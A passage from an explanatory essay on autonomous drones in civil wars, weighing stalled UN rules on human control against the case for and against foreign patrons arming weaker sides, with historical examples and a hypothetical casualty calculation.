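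It is unclear how much of this will survive. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control.

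Early rules have one encouraging precedent. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that states banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. But armies had little need of blinding lasers, whereas a drone that keeps working when its pilot's signal is jammed is useful to nearly everyone. Rebels will also have no vote on the rules. Some may accept them anyway, as dozens of armed groups have given up landmines in agreements with the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. But the groups most willing to sign are probably those with the most to gain from foreign approval, and those are not the groups most likely to attack a crowd with a drone swarm.

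### Should outsiders refuse to arm the weaker side?

If strong-side desperation is real, the foreign patron that arms the Hill Front is partly responsible if Varda's army then shells towns. The political scientist Alan Kuperman made a related argument in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008). He argued that the hope of foreign help encouraged weak groups in Bosnia and Kosovo to take up arms, which provoked retaliation against civilians whom nobody was ready to protect.

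The usual reply is that an unarmed group is at its enemy's mercy, and Bosnia is also the standard example of this. The UN arms embargo of 1991 covered all of Yugoslavia, but Bosnian Serb forces had inherited heavy weapons from the Yugoslav army, while the Bosnian government had very few. Britain and France opposed lifting the embargo, partly because they expected more weapons to intensify the war and endanger their peacekeepers. Serb forces killed most of their civilian victims in 1992, when their advantage was greatest. In July 1995 they murdered about 8,000 men and boys after capturing Srebrenica. The war was turning against them by then, so desperation may have contributed to the massacre, but it can hardly explain the killings of 1992.

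The same war shows that a weaker side can misuse the arms it gets. Croatia rebuilt its army despite the embargo and recaptured most of its Serb-held territory in August 1995. Up to 200,000 Serbs fled, and Croatian forces killed hundreds of civilians.

A decision about arming the weaker side should compare the escalation that the weapons might provoke with what the stronger side would do if it won. Suppose that without drones Varda has a 60 per cent chance of retaking the mining province, and that it would kill 10,000 people in reprisals if it did. The expected toll is 6,000. With drones on the rebel side the chance falls to 20 per cent, but the army shells towns and kills 2,000 people a year. After *y* years the expected toll is

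2,000 + 2,000*y*.

With these invented numbers, arming the rebels saves lives if the war ends within two years but leads to more deaths if it lasts longer. This is why it matters that Schwartz and colleagues expect drones to prolong civil wars. A supplier also needs to know how the stronger side treats people under its control. Ukraine's allies had good evidence of this from Bucha by April 2022.

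Withholding weapons also rewards threats. If a government can keep its enemy weak by hinting that it will gas towns or use a nuclear weapon, it has a reason to hint more often, and so do governments that are watching. This is a strong objection to a general policy of denial, but when the threatened harm is nuclear war, even a small chance that the threat is genuine may justify withholding a particular missile or limiting where the recipient may fire it.

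Whether denial would work depends on who else is selling. It would achieve little in Sudan, where each side has several sources of drones. The closest test of whether denial protects civilians is Myanmar, where China's restrictions did hurt the resistance. The result is discouraging, because the army's air strikes peaked as the resistance was losing its lead in drones. The army's new equipment may explain the increase better than the restrictions do, but there is no sign that weakening the resistance made the army hold back.

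The case for denying drones to the stronger side is often better than the case for denying them to the weaker side. Schwartz and colleagues write that cheap drones arguably added thousands of civilian casualties in Ethiopia and made the government less willing to negotiate. A supplier worried about provoking atrocities could start by refusing to sell to governments that bomb displacement camps.

Outsiders can also choose what to give and on what terms. Jammers and interceptors protect towns from drones, though not from shells, and they threaten the other side's army less than attack drones do. A patron can also threaten to stop sending drones or updating their software if the group it supports attacks civilians. Autonomous drones may give the patron more leverage than rifles would, because their software needs frequent updates. The threat works only if the patron cares about civilians and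 the group has no other supplier.
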